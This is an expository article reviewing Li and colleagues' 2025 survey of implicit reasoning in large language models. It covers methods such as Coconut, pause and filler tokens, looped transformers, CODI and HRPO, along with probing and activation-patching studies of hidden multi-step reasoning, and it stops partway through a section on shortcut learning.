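# Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models: The 2025 Survey by Li and Colleagues

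## The survey, its definition and its classification of methods

Implicit reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a large language model carries out in its internal computations, writing down only the answer. Many papers call it latent reasoning. In explicit reasoning, the model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, September 2025) surveys the research on implicit reasoning and proposes a way to classify it. Its nine authors work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), Jilin University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Yale.

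Li and colleagues were motivated mainly by the time and computing power that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 use to write long chains of steps. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) gives figures for two small models of the same size, one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and the other a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the DeepSeek-trained model wrote 1,919 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem and got 83.5% right, while the Qwen model wrote 447 and got 85.7% right. On the much harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the DeepSeek-trained model wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem and solved 28%, while the Qwen model wrote about 1,100 and solved 11%. Longer reasoning therefore helps on hard problems but not on easy ones, and implicit reasoning is attractive because it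 might provide that gain without the written steps. Li and colleagues observe that most earlier reviews of reasoning in language models dealt with written reasoning.

### What happens between question and answer

If a carton holds 3 rows of 4 eggs and 5 eggs break, finding how many are left takes two steps: 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 5 = 7.

A language model turns each token of the question into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights. Each layer updates the vector at each position using information from earlier positions. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the top layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and it draws the next token from those probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward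 pass, and in an ordinary model it produces one new token.

If the model writes out its steps as a chain of thought, it first produces something like "three rows of four make 12". The 12 is now part of the text, so it is available to every layer in the next forward pass, and only the subtraction remains. If the model must write the answer at once, solving the problem in two steps requires it to represent 12 internally, early enough for later layers to subtract 5. But a model that has seen enough egg problems could also produce 7 from a learned association, without representing 12 at all, and the output would be the same.

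Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, write the difference between the two routes as a pair of update rules:

$$y_{t+1} = \text{Decode}(\text{Transform}(x_t, S_t)) \qquad\qquad z_{t+1} = \text{Transform}(z_t, S_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the model's internal activation at step $t$, and $S_t$ is what the model has stored from earlier positions. The rule on the left ends by decoding the result into a token $y$. The rule on the right skips the decoding and carries the vector $z$ into the next step.

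Zhu and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits of information, while a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers can hold 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much. This figure measures capacity and doesn't show how much of it a model uses for reasoning. The comparison also makes written reasoning look narrower than it is, because later positions can still draw on the stored contents of $S_t$ while the model writes. The token limits only what passes from the top layer back to the bottom layer.

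### The definition

Li and colleagues describe all reasoning by a language model as a process in two stages:

$$z_{1:M} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:M})$$

Given an input $x$, the model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, first samples a trace $z_{1:M}$ of $M$ intermediate steps, then samples an answer $a$ given both the input and the trace. In explicit reasoning, the model writes these steps in natural language. In implicit reasoning, the trace is a sequence of internal states $h_{1:L}$, which may be hidden activations or "latent tokens" (vectors that occupy a token's place in the sequence without representing a word), and the model outputs only the answer.

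They then compare the two kinds on six dimensions:

- Visibility: written steps are in plain view, while hidden ones stay inside the model.
- Efficiency: written reasoning is slow and expensive, and hidden reasoning is compact and faster.
- Interpretability: a reader can check written steps directly but needs indirect tools for hidden ones, such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from hidden states.
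- Diversity: a written chain commits to one line of reasoning, whereas a hidden trace can hold several alternatives at once.
- Supervision: trainers can correct written reasoning step by step, but have to shape hidden reasoning through objectives set on internal vectors.
- Likeness to human thought: written reasoning resembles explaining aloud and hidden reasoning resembles thinking silently, a parallel the authors qualify with "arguably".

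The first and third items are nearly the same difference. The claim about diversity holds for a single written chain, but a user can also explore alternatives by sampling twenty chains and taking a vote, which uses more tokens.

### Three classes of method

Li and colleagues classify methods by how and where the internal computation takes place. Latent optimization, by far the largest class, trains or adjusts internal representations so that they replace written steps. Its subtypes differ in the size of the unit they work on. CoCoMix, by Tack and colleagues, works on single tokens, extracting concepts from a model's hidden states and interleaving them with the ordinary token representations. Coconut, by Hao and colleagues, works on whole trajectories, feeding the final hidden state back to the model as its next input in place of a written step. ICoT-KD, by Deng and colleagues, works on internal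 states. It trains a network to predict the hidden states of a "teacher" that writes its steps, and a student model uses those predictions to answer directly.

Signal-guided control inserts special tokens or other signals that prompt or steer extra computation. Goyal and colleagues use pause tokens, which are learnable dummy tokens that delay the answer and give the model more positions at which to compute. Thinkless uses two signals, one to start a short response and one to start a long one.

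Layer-recurrent execution runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, repeats a shared block of layers a variable number of times.

| Class | Subtype | Example | Methods listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent optimization | Token level | CoCoMix | 4 |
| Latent optimization | Trajectory level | Coconut | 17 |
| Latent optimization | Internal-state level | ICoT-KD | 7 |
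| Signal-guided control | One signal type | Pause tokens | 7 |
| Signal-guided control | Several signal types | Thinkless | 2 |
| Layer-recurrent execution | None | Huginn | 5 |

Two earlier surveys from 2025 cover much of the same research but organize it differently. One of them, *Reasoning Beyond Language* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), came out in May. Li and colleagues describe it as taking four perspectives: token-wise strategies, internal mechanisms, analysis and applications. Its November revision instead sorts the methods by direction. Horizontal methods add latent thoughts along the sequence before the answer, and vertical methods repeat computation through the layers.

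The July survey by Zhu and colleagues uses "vertical" and "horizontal" a little differently. It defines vertical recurrence as looping activations through layers, and horizontal recurrence as carrying a hidden state along a long sequence as a kind of memory. It also treats text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage in parallel over many rounds, as a route to reasoning of unlimited depth. Li and colleagues do not include these models in their three classes, but they do give special tokens and benchmarks separate treatment.

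How a survey classifies PonderingLM, by Zeng and colleagues, depends on the principle it uses. Before producing each token, this model runs several forward passes, each time feeding back an average of all the vocabulary's vectors, weighted by its current predictions. Chen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both put it with the vertical, looping methods. Li and colleagues put it under trajectory-level latent optimization, although it reuses the same layers before each token, which is how they characterise layer-recurrent execution. Their classes concern what the training changes, what someone adds to the input, and how the network is built, so one method can easily belong to all of them. Li and colleagues call the classes complementary and compatible, so the overlap is no contradiction, but it makes the classification more useful for finding methods than for explaining them.

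Li and colleagues said they wrote a new survey because nobody had yet examined the mechanisms by which reasoning unfolds inside a model. That seems too strong, since both earlier surveys have sections on internal mechanisms.

### Testing the classification against the definition

The survey's formula for implicit reasoning has an input, a sequence of internal states and an answer, so it fits every forward pass, including plain recall. A model asked for the capital of France, for example, computes hidden states at every layer and then writes "Paris". Only the phrase "multi-step" in the prose around the formula excludes such cases, and the definition includes no test for whether a computation had more than one step.

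The notation hides a further difficulty. In an ordinary forward pass the question and the weights completely fix the hidden states, so that $h = f(x)$. Conditioning on $h$ as well as $x$ then adds nothing:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x, h) = \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

The two stages reduce to the statement that the model answers the question. With written steps they remain distinct, because the model draws each token at random and different chains can lead to different answers. The overall probability of an answer is then a sum over chains, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x, y)$. A few of the listed methods also sample their hidden traces. For example, Latent Thought Models, by Kong and colleagues, start from vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution. For most of the rest, the formula is shorthand, and Li and colleagues call it a simplified notation. A definition that separated reasoning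 from recall would have to require more of the trace. In the egg problem, it would have to require that some internal state represent 12 and that the answer depend on that state.

It is also unclear what makes a trace implicit. When Li and colleagues introduce the two-stage formula, they allow the trace to consist of natural-language tokens and treat it as implicit if the user can't see it, but they word their formal definition in terms of internal states. By the first criterion, a chatbot that writes a chain of thought and hides it from the customer is reasoning implicitly. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by distinguishing reasoning in discrete tokens from reasoning in vectors or transformations of hidden states.

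Some of the listed methods fail both criteria. In *CoT-Valve*, Ma, Wan and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a model's weights that controls the length of its written chain of thought. Moving the weights further in that direction makes the chain shorter. Applied to QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, the method cut the average chain on GSM8K from 741 tokens to 225, while accuracy fell from 95.07% to 94.92%. On AIME problems, it cut the chain from 6,827 tokens to 4,629, with one more wrong answer. The remaining text is still readable, so CoT-Valve shortens explicit reasoning but doesn't make it implicit. Ma and colleagues themselves mention Coconut and similar methods as a different line of work that moves reasoning from language into hidden space.

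Thinkless is no better a fit, because its control token selects either a long written chain of thought or a concise written response. The model used the long form for every problem on AIME 2024 and for 13% of problems on GSM8K, where its responses averaged 624 tokens. Even the short form contains written working. Fang and colleagues took their short training examples from a Qwen mathematics model, and a model of that type averages 447 tokens on GSM8K, far more than a bare answer needs. The only other method listed with several signal types, by Jin and colleagues, splits a response into what Li and colleagues describe as "explicit actions" of recalling and reasoning. The subtype therefore has no clear example of implicit reasoning.

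*Quiet-STaR* is harder to classify. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a model to generate a short rationale after every token of a text, between learned markers for the start and end of a thought. The model then blends its predictions with and without the rationale, and training favours rationales that make the following text more likely. The reasoning is implicit by the criterion of visibility, because the rationales never enter the visible text, but explicit by the criterion of medium, because they consist of ordinary tokens.

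Whether the reasoning is in words also seems to affect performance. Without training on either test, the method raised accuracy from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Zelikman and colleagues report that reasoning in language helped significantly more than a single pause token, which takes up a position but contains no words. The survey nonetheless puts both methods in the same subtype.

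Defining implicit reasoning by its medium is more useful than defining it by whether the user sees it, because a definition based on visibility describes a display setting as much as a kind of computation. If "implicit" means that the intermediate steps stay in hidden states, then CoT-Valve and Thinkless are evidence about how much text a model can omit, but they leave open whether it can reason without any.

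### The six limitations

Li and colleagues end with six limitations of the field as they found it in 2025.

1. Hidden computation is opaque, so researchers cannot tell whether a model is reasoning in several steps or exploiting memorised knowledge and spurious correlations.
2. Control is weak and reliability poor, because users have no built-in means of guiding or correcting the process and it often fails silently.
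3. Implicit methods often give less accurate final answers than explicit ones.
4. There is no standard evaluation: studies have used more than 70 datasets, with little consistency between them, and score almost nothing except the final answer.
5. Many methods depend on special architectural components, and researchers have usually tested them on small models.
6. Most methods still depend on written reasoning for their training, although such text is costly to produce and unavailable in many domains.

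## Experiments that train models to reason without written steps

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built Coconut mainly on GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Coconut's scores are low by current standards, but the experiment included enough variants to examine why the method works. The figures below come from the paper's August 2026 revision.

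### Coconut: hidden states as inputs

Hao and colleagues call a final hidden state that Coconut feeds back as its next input a continuous thought. If the model starts reasoning at position $i$, its inputs up to position $t$ are

$$E_t = [e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}]$$

where $e(x)$ is the vector for token $x$ and $h$ is the final hidden state at a position. After a fixed number of thoughts, a special marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

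GPT-2 never received its own hidden states as inputs during its original training, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues teach it with a curriculum that removes written steps stage by stage. The model first trains on full written solutions. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ of these hidden states, called continuous thoughts, replace the first $k$ written steps, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step.

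Suppose the egg problem also asks what the remaining eggs cost at 2 dollars each. The steps are then 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 × 2 = 14. With $c = 2$, stage 1 replaces 3 × 4 = 12 with two thoughts, and the model still writes the other two steps. Stage 2 uses four thoughts and leaves only 7 × 2 = 14 in writing. Stage 3 uses six thoughts, followed directly by the answer. Training on this example at this stage takes seven forward passes, because each thought needs the previous one as input and a last pass computes the error on the remaining text. The passes have to run one after another, which slows training.

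The training objective scores only the text that follows the thoughts. It never compares a thought with the written step it replaced, so a thought can hold any information that helps the model predict that text.

For mathematics, Hao and colleagues trained on about 385,000 synthetic solutions to GSM8K-style problems, with six thoughts in the final stage. For logic, they made a dataset called ProsQA. Each problem lists statements such as "Every shumpus is a rempus" and then asks whether, say, Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The statements form a graph with about 23 nodes and 36 links on average, and the right answer is about four links from the start. Guessing would get half of these questions right.

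| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| iCoT (no thoughts, gradual removal of tokens) | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Curriculum with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Pause tokens without the curriculum | 16.4% | 75.9% |
| Continuous thoughts without the curriculum | 14.4% | 76.1% |

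On GSM8K, Coconut achieved two-thirds of the accuracy gain that written steps provide, and took 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26. On ProsQA, it was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than reasoning with written steps.

The benefit was smaller on larger models. Compared with a baseline with no written steps, Coconut with one thought per step raised GSM8K accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and from 42.2% to 43.6% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models' more extensive training on language makes it harder for them to switch to another medium.

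### Do the thoughts search several branches at once?

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to search. Their chain-of-thought model often followed one branch to a dead end and then generated a nonexistent link to continue. They argue that a continuous thought can hold several branches at once, so the model can explore the graph breadth-first and discard branches as it nears the end.

The researchers cut short the latent phase, in which the model reasons without written steps, and made it continue in words. One problem starts from Alex, who belongs to four categories. After one latent thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to the category "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. A search that always followed the best option so far would have stayed with lempus. Across the test set, the probabilities were more evenly spread after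 one thought than after two. The model was also better at telling right branches from wrong ones near the ends of the graph, which is a reason to delay choosing a branch.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because any language model can spread its probability over several next words without exploring several branches. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues later showed theoretically that a continuous thought can encode several paths in superposition, but only tests on the hidden states can establish whether a trained model does this.

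### What causes the gain?

Hao and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the method, and the results are evidence against search as the main explanation. On ProsQA, a model trained with the same curriculum but with nothing replacing the removed steps scored 95.5%, 1.5 points below Coconut. iCoT, an earlier method by Deng, Choi and Shieber that removes the written chain a few tokens at a time, scored slightly higher than Coconut without using any continuous thoughts. GPT-2 can evidently learn to answer these questions in one forward pass, whether by search or by a shortcut, if training removes the written steps gradually. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on this task.

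The results were different on GSM8K. The curriculum alone raised accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%. Adding pause tokens to it raised accuracy to 24.1%, and adding continuous thoughts instead raised it to 34.1%. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the components are added, so the gains don't simply add up. Adding continuous thoughts to the curriculum gained 12.5 points, but adding them to answer-only training lost 2.1, so they helped only when the model had learned from written steps how to use them.

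iCoT reached 30.0% on GSM8K without continuous thoughts, while Coconut's own curriculum reached 21.6% without them. The two methods differ mainly in how gradually they remove the written reasoning. A better removal schedule might therefore have produced much of the gain that, judging by the table, seems to come from continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues took the iCoT figure from the earlier paper and left combining the two methods to future work.

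### Pause tokens and filler tokens

The pause tokens in Coconut's ablations come from Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*. They added one new token to the vocabulary and inserted it at random into 10% of the positions in the pretraining text. When they later trained the model on a particular task, they put 10 or 50 copies of the token between the question and the answer. They discarded the model's outputs at those positions and read its answer from the output after the last copy.

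Using pauses from pretraining onward raised a 1-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy by 18 points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, and by one point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When Goyal and colleagues introduced the pauses only after ordinary pretraining, the gains were smaller and disappeared on some tasks. This agrees with Coconut's pause-token baseline, which did no better than training on answers alone.

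In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether extra positions could help a model even if they held only dots. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle called 3SUM, where the task is to tell whether a list contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in zero. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the model got 100% right when trained with dots before the answer. The version trained without dots got 66%, which is close to chance, even though it trained for five times as many passes over the data.

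Dots can help with the puzzle because its parts are independent. The model can add one pair of items at each dot, check in the next layer whether a third item completes the pair, and then, at the answer position, look across all the dots for a match. To check that the model was using the dots this way, Pfau and colleagues froze most of a trained model and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number.

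Models had difficulty learning to use dots. A model trained only on dots stayed at about 71% accuracy on longer lists. Training succeeded when half of the examples contained written solutions that broke the puzzle into independent pairs. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not help, which is a problem for the method because most written reasoning has that form.

Dots and pauses can't speed up a calculation that has to happen in order. Each extra position starts from a fixed input, and each layer uses only the results of the layer below, so adding positions never lets a calculation pass through more layers than the model has. Goyal and colleagues explain that with $K$ input tokens, $M$ pauses and $L$ layers, the model performs $K + M$ computations in parallel in each layer, but its depth is still $L$. If the model writes $M$ tokens instead, each one comes out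 of the top layer and goes back in at the bottom, so the depth grows to roughly $M \cdot L$.

Continuous thoughts add depth in the same way as written tokens. In a 12-layer version of GPT-2, six pause tokens leave the depth at 12, while six continuous thoughts and the final pass give 7 × 12 = 84. The most informative comparison in Coconut's table is therefore between the scores of 24.1% and 34.1% on GSM8K. Both models had the same curriculum and extra positions before the answer, but only the higher-scoring one could feed its results back. Feedback added almost nothing on ProsQA, so one pass through the layers was apparently enough there.

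Pfau and colleagues describe the limit more formally. If a transformer, the layered architecture behind nearly all current language models, answers at once, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of components. Adding dots makes the circuit wider but keeps the model within this class. With a long enough written chain, the model can solve problems that researchers believe lie outside TC⁰, such as working out the result of a long series of shuffles.

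In 2023, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary benchmarks, but newer models can benefit from them. *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026) tested two large open-weight models on questions that require adding two remembered facts. The accuracy of one of them, Kimi K2, rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when 50 counting tokens separated the question from the answer. The prompt included five examples with filler, but the experiment involved no further training. Filler before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

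### Running the same layers several times

Layer-recurrent models, or looped transformers, add depth by reusing layers. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) points out that this makes their depth independent of their number of parameters.

Huginn, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has three blocks. The prelude turns the input text $x$ into vectors $e$. The core block takes $e$ and a state $s$, which starts as random noise, and returns a new state. After $r$ loops, the coda turns the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token:

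$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The prelude and coda have two layers each and the core has four, so 32 loops give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, which lets a user choose the number when running the model.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Its accuracy on reasoning tests rises with the number of loops and then levels off, sooner on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, than on GSM8K. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn uses about as much computation at the highest loop counts as a 50-billion-parameter model. Unlike Coconut, Huginn needed no specially prepared reasoning data. It loops before every token it produces, including the tokens of any steps it writes out, so the better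 scores show that extra depth helps but not how much written reasoning the loops could replace. Geiping and colleagues trained one model at this scale and call it a proof of concept.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a looped model can simulate $T$ steps of a chain of thought with $T$ loops, so in theory loops could replace all the written steps. Writing a chain of thought is also a loop, since each pass through the model adds one token. A looped model updates every position on each pass, so it can imitate the chain by masking the updates it doesn't need. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

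*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares several designs and lists layer recurrence, or looping, as using no extra context, whereas written tokens, pauses and continuous thoughts all take up positions in the text. But *LoopCoder-v2* points out that each loop increases waiting time by adding another pass through the shared block, and that standard implementations store separate results for each loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops.

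### Progress on accuracy and supervision

Two of the limitations that Li and colleagues listed were lower accuracy and dependence on written reasoning. CODI, by Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, made progress on accuracy. Shen and colleagues blamed Coconut's weaker results on its curriculum, because a model that forgets something at one stage carries the error into the next. CODI trains in a single stage and uses one model in two roles. As teacher, the model learns to write out the steps and the answer. As student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A third part of the training objective pulls the two together at one position, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer:

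$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \text{sg}[h^l_{\text{teacher}}] - h^l_{\text{student}} \right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of layers, and "sg" makes this term train only the student, not the teacher. The teacher's hidden state at the colon reflects all the steps the teacher has just processed, and the student has to reach a similar state through its thoughts.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 44.1% that Shen and colleagues got from training on written steps, and ran 2.7 times as fast. With the larger Llama 3.2, which has 1 billion parameters, CODI scored 55.6%, six points below the 61.6% from training on written steps.

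CODI also depends on written steps at least as much as Coconut does. GPT-2's score fell to 24.5% without the loss term that links student to teacher, even though the same model was still learning to write out solutions. Shen and colleagues had to remove the last written step from the teacher's examples. When they left it in, the teacher could copy the answer from that step, so its hidden state at the colon carried less of the reasoning and the student's score dropped to 31.7%.

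More recent methods change how the model produces its thoughts. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* describes two such methods. LaDiR, by Kang and colleagues, starts from noise and refines a whole block of thoughts together. NF-CoT, by Tu and colleagues, generates thoughts one at a time from a learned probability distribution. Both learn their thoughts by compressing written solutions, so they still need those solutions for training.

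In *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models without written solutions. Their method, HRPO, has the model try each problem several times and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model still samples a token at every reasoning step, but its next input mixes that token's vector with an average of all the vocabulary's vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. At the start of training, the input is almost entirely the token's vector, and the average's share can grow from there. When Yue and colleagues fed back raw hidden states instead, as Coconut does, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced nonsense and received no reward.

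With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, HRPO scored 84.5% on GSM8K and 61.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses tokens alone, scored 83.4% and 60.2%. The difference on GSM8K is about 15 problems out of 1,319, which could easily be due to chance. GRPO did better on a set of science and mathematics questions. HRPO's reasoning is also readable from start to finish, so it is best described as written reasoning with an additional hidden channel. Its high scores are therefore not evidence that a model can reason without the text.

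Latent Thought Flow, from June 2026, comes closer to removing both. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, let the model sample each thought from a Gaussian distribution and decide after each one whether to stop. A sequence $\tau$ of $T$ thoughts earns the reward

$$R(\tau) = V(\tau)\, e^{-\lambda T}$$

where $V$ measures the quality of the answer and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the model towards the sequence with the highest reward. Zou and colleagues instead train it to produce each sequence with a probability proportional to its reward, which keeps several good routes to an answer available.

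The method scored 37.1% on GSM8K with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 53.1% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using between three and four thoughts per problem. By default, training also uses written solutions to keep early thoughts meaningful. When Zou and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model without those solutions, it scored 37.2%, with slightly longer sequences. Among these experiments, that result is the best evidence that a model can learn to use continuous thoughts from answers alone. Coconut failed to do this without its curriculum.

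Zou and colleagues also report that their method beats written chains of thought, but that comparison is unreliable because they trained their own model for the task and only prompted the chain-of-thought model. The prompted model scored 15.7% at 1 billion parameters and 19.2% at 8 billion, whereas Yue and colleagues report 85.4% on GSM8K for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using written steps and a few examples in the prompt. The baselines for other latent methods are doubtful too, since Zou and colleagues report 13.3% for CODI on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, but Shen and colleagues reported 55.6%. On MATH, with a single thought per problem, Latent Thought Flow scored 17.3% at 8 billion parameters.

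## Evidence from inside the models: probes, circuits and interventions

A right answer without written steps may come from several hidden reasoning steps or from a single learned association, so researchers have looked for such steps inside the models. Li and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds. Structural evidence concerns what different layers do. Yang and colleagues, for instance, found that language models carry out the parts of a composite task in order, at successively deeper layers. Behavioural evidence comes from how a model trains and answers, for example when it learns to skip steps that it used to write. Representation-based evidence comes from reading or altering hidden states.

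The three kinds overlap, and the difference between reading a hidden state and altering it matters more for judging the results.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

To test whether a model represents 12 when it solves the egg problem, a researcher can run it on thousands of similar problems with different numbers. Each time, she saves the hidden state $h$ at one layer and position and labels it with $z$, the product of rows and eggs. She then trains a linear function $f_\phi$, called the probe, to predict $z$ from $h$. The probing accuracy is the share of test problems on which the probe predicts $z$ correctly.

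Training a probe doesn't change the language model. A related tool, the logit lens, needs no training. It multiplies a layer's hidden state by the model's own output matrix, as if that layer were the last, and ranks tokens by the resulting scores.

A high probe score means that the product can be decoded from the model's state, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe could compute 12 from a state that stores only 3 and 4, which is a reason to keep probes linear. Even if the state does contain 12, later layers may compute the answer without it.

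A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on a carton with 2 rows of 4 eggs, then copies the hidden state into the same place while the model works on the original problem. If that state supplies the product, 8 replaces 12 and the answer changes from 7 to 3. A change to 3 is much better evidence than a change to another number, because damaging almost any part of a model can produce a wrong answer.

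This method, activation patching, does not show whether the copied state contained the product or just the number of rows. To test this, the state can be copied from a carton with 2 rows of 6, which also holds 12 eggs. The answer should stay at 7 if the state carries the product, but should again be 3 if it carries only the number of rows. Causal scrubbing makes this kind of swap across many pairs of inputs and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

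### Small transformers trained from scratch

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, worked out most of the algorithm used by a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters. The model receives the links of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and writes the path from root to goal. It must identify the branch that leads to the goal before it writes the first node. It wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

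The model works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, it copies the start of each link to the position of the link's end, so that one position holds the whole link. A probe could barely recover the links from these positions before that layer (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect) and recovered them perfectly afterwards. Each later layer finds the link that ends at the current node and fetches its start, which moves the search one level up the tree. A model with $L$ layers can climb $L - 1$ links this way, so this six-layer model can climb five.

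If this account is right, the output of the attention head in layer $\ell$ encodes the node $\ell - 1$ links above the goal. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped that head's output between trees with the same node in that position. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes and joins the partial paths, which it stores at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Overwriting those positions had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect at five and a large effect beyond that. Like the filler dots in the 3SUM experiment, the spare positions add parallel work but no depth. When this isn't enough, the model guesses, favouring nodes that are not dead ends.

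Other experiments test when a model learns such a procedure instead of memorising answers. They use two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, where the first identifies the subject of the second. For example, answering "When was Barack's wife born?" requires knowing that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, the linking item that the question doesn't name.

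In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities, 20 for each. The training data contained all of these "atomic" facts, plus 7.2 two-hop ("inferred") facts for every atomic fact available for combination. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of the training data, but its accuracy on new combinations had never risen above 9.2%. When training continued for roughly 50 times as long, accuracy on new combinations approached 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

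The circuit that emerged looks up the first fact in the lower layers, holds the bridge entity at layer 5, and looks up the second fact in the upper layers. The logit lens could read the bridge entity at layer 5 throughout this period, but changing that state hardly affected the answer at first. The effect grew only as the model began to generalise.

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each solution has to store. Their training data has 40,000 atomic facts and about 274,000 inferred facts, so memorising everything means storing about 314,000 items. The two-hop circuit stores each atomic fact at most twice, so it needs no more than 80,000 items. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. The circuit's advantage grows with the ratio of inferred to atomic facts. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new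 combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect.

When Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the atomic facts out of all the two-hop training examples, the model never learned to combine those facts with each other, even after 2 million steps. The circuit looks up the second hop in the upper layers, but training never required the model to store a second copy of those facts there.

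In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the two hops separately and found three stages. The model first memorised its training data, then learned to answer new combinations of facts it had already seen in two-hop questions, and finally answered questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own. It still failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own. The third stage does not contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because their test used reserved facts for both hops, and both models fail on such questions.

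Ye and colleagues also removed certain facts from the second hop of every training question. The model then failed whenever it needed one of those facts as the second hop, though it could still use them as the first. This fits the idea that a fact must be stored at the right depth.

Their patching test is useful because it predicts a specific answer. For example, they take the hidden state for "Barack's wife" from a question about her year of birth and insert it into a question about the home town of Anna's boss. The patch succeeds only if the model then names Michelle's home town. This worked mainly in the middle layers, and almost never during the memorisation stage. At that stage the model could answer hardly any new two-hop questions, yet the logit lens could already recover the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases.

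Later, the hidden states that different questions produced for the same bridge entity came to point in similar directions. The upper layers could then presumably handle them all in the same way.

### When a shortcut is available

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a model learns to reason can depend on the order of the premises. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of addition and subtraction with up to five steps, using arithmetic modulo 23 so that every number was one token. When the premises followed the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of the lengths it had trained on. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though it had trained on neither.

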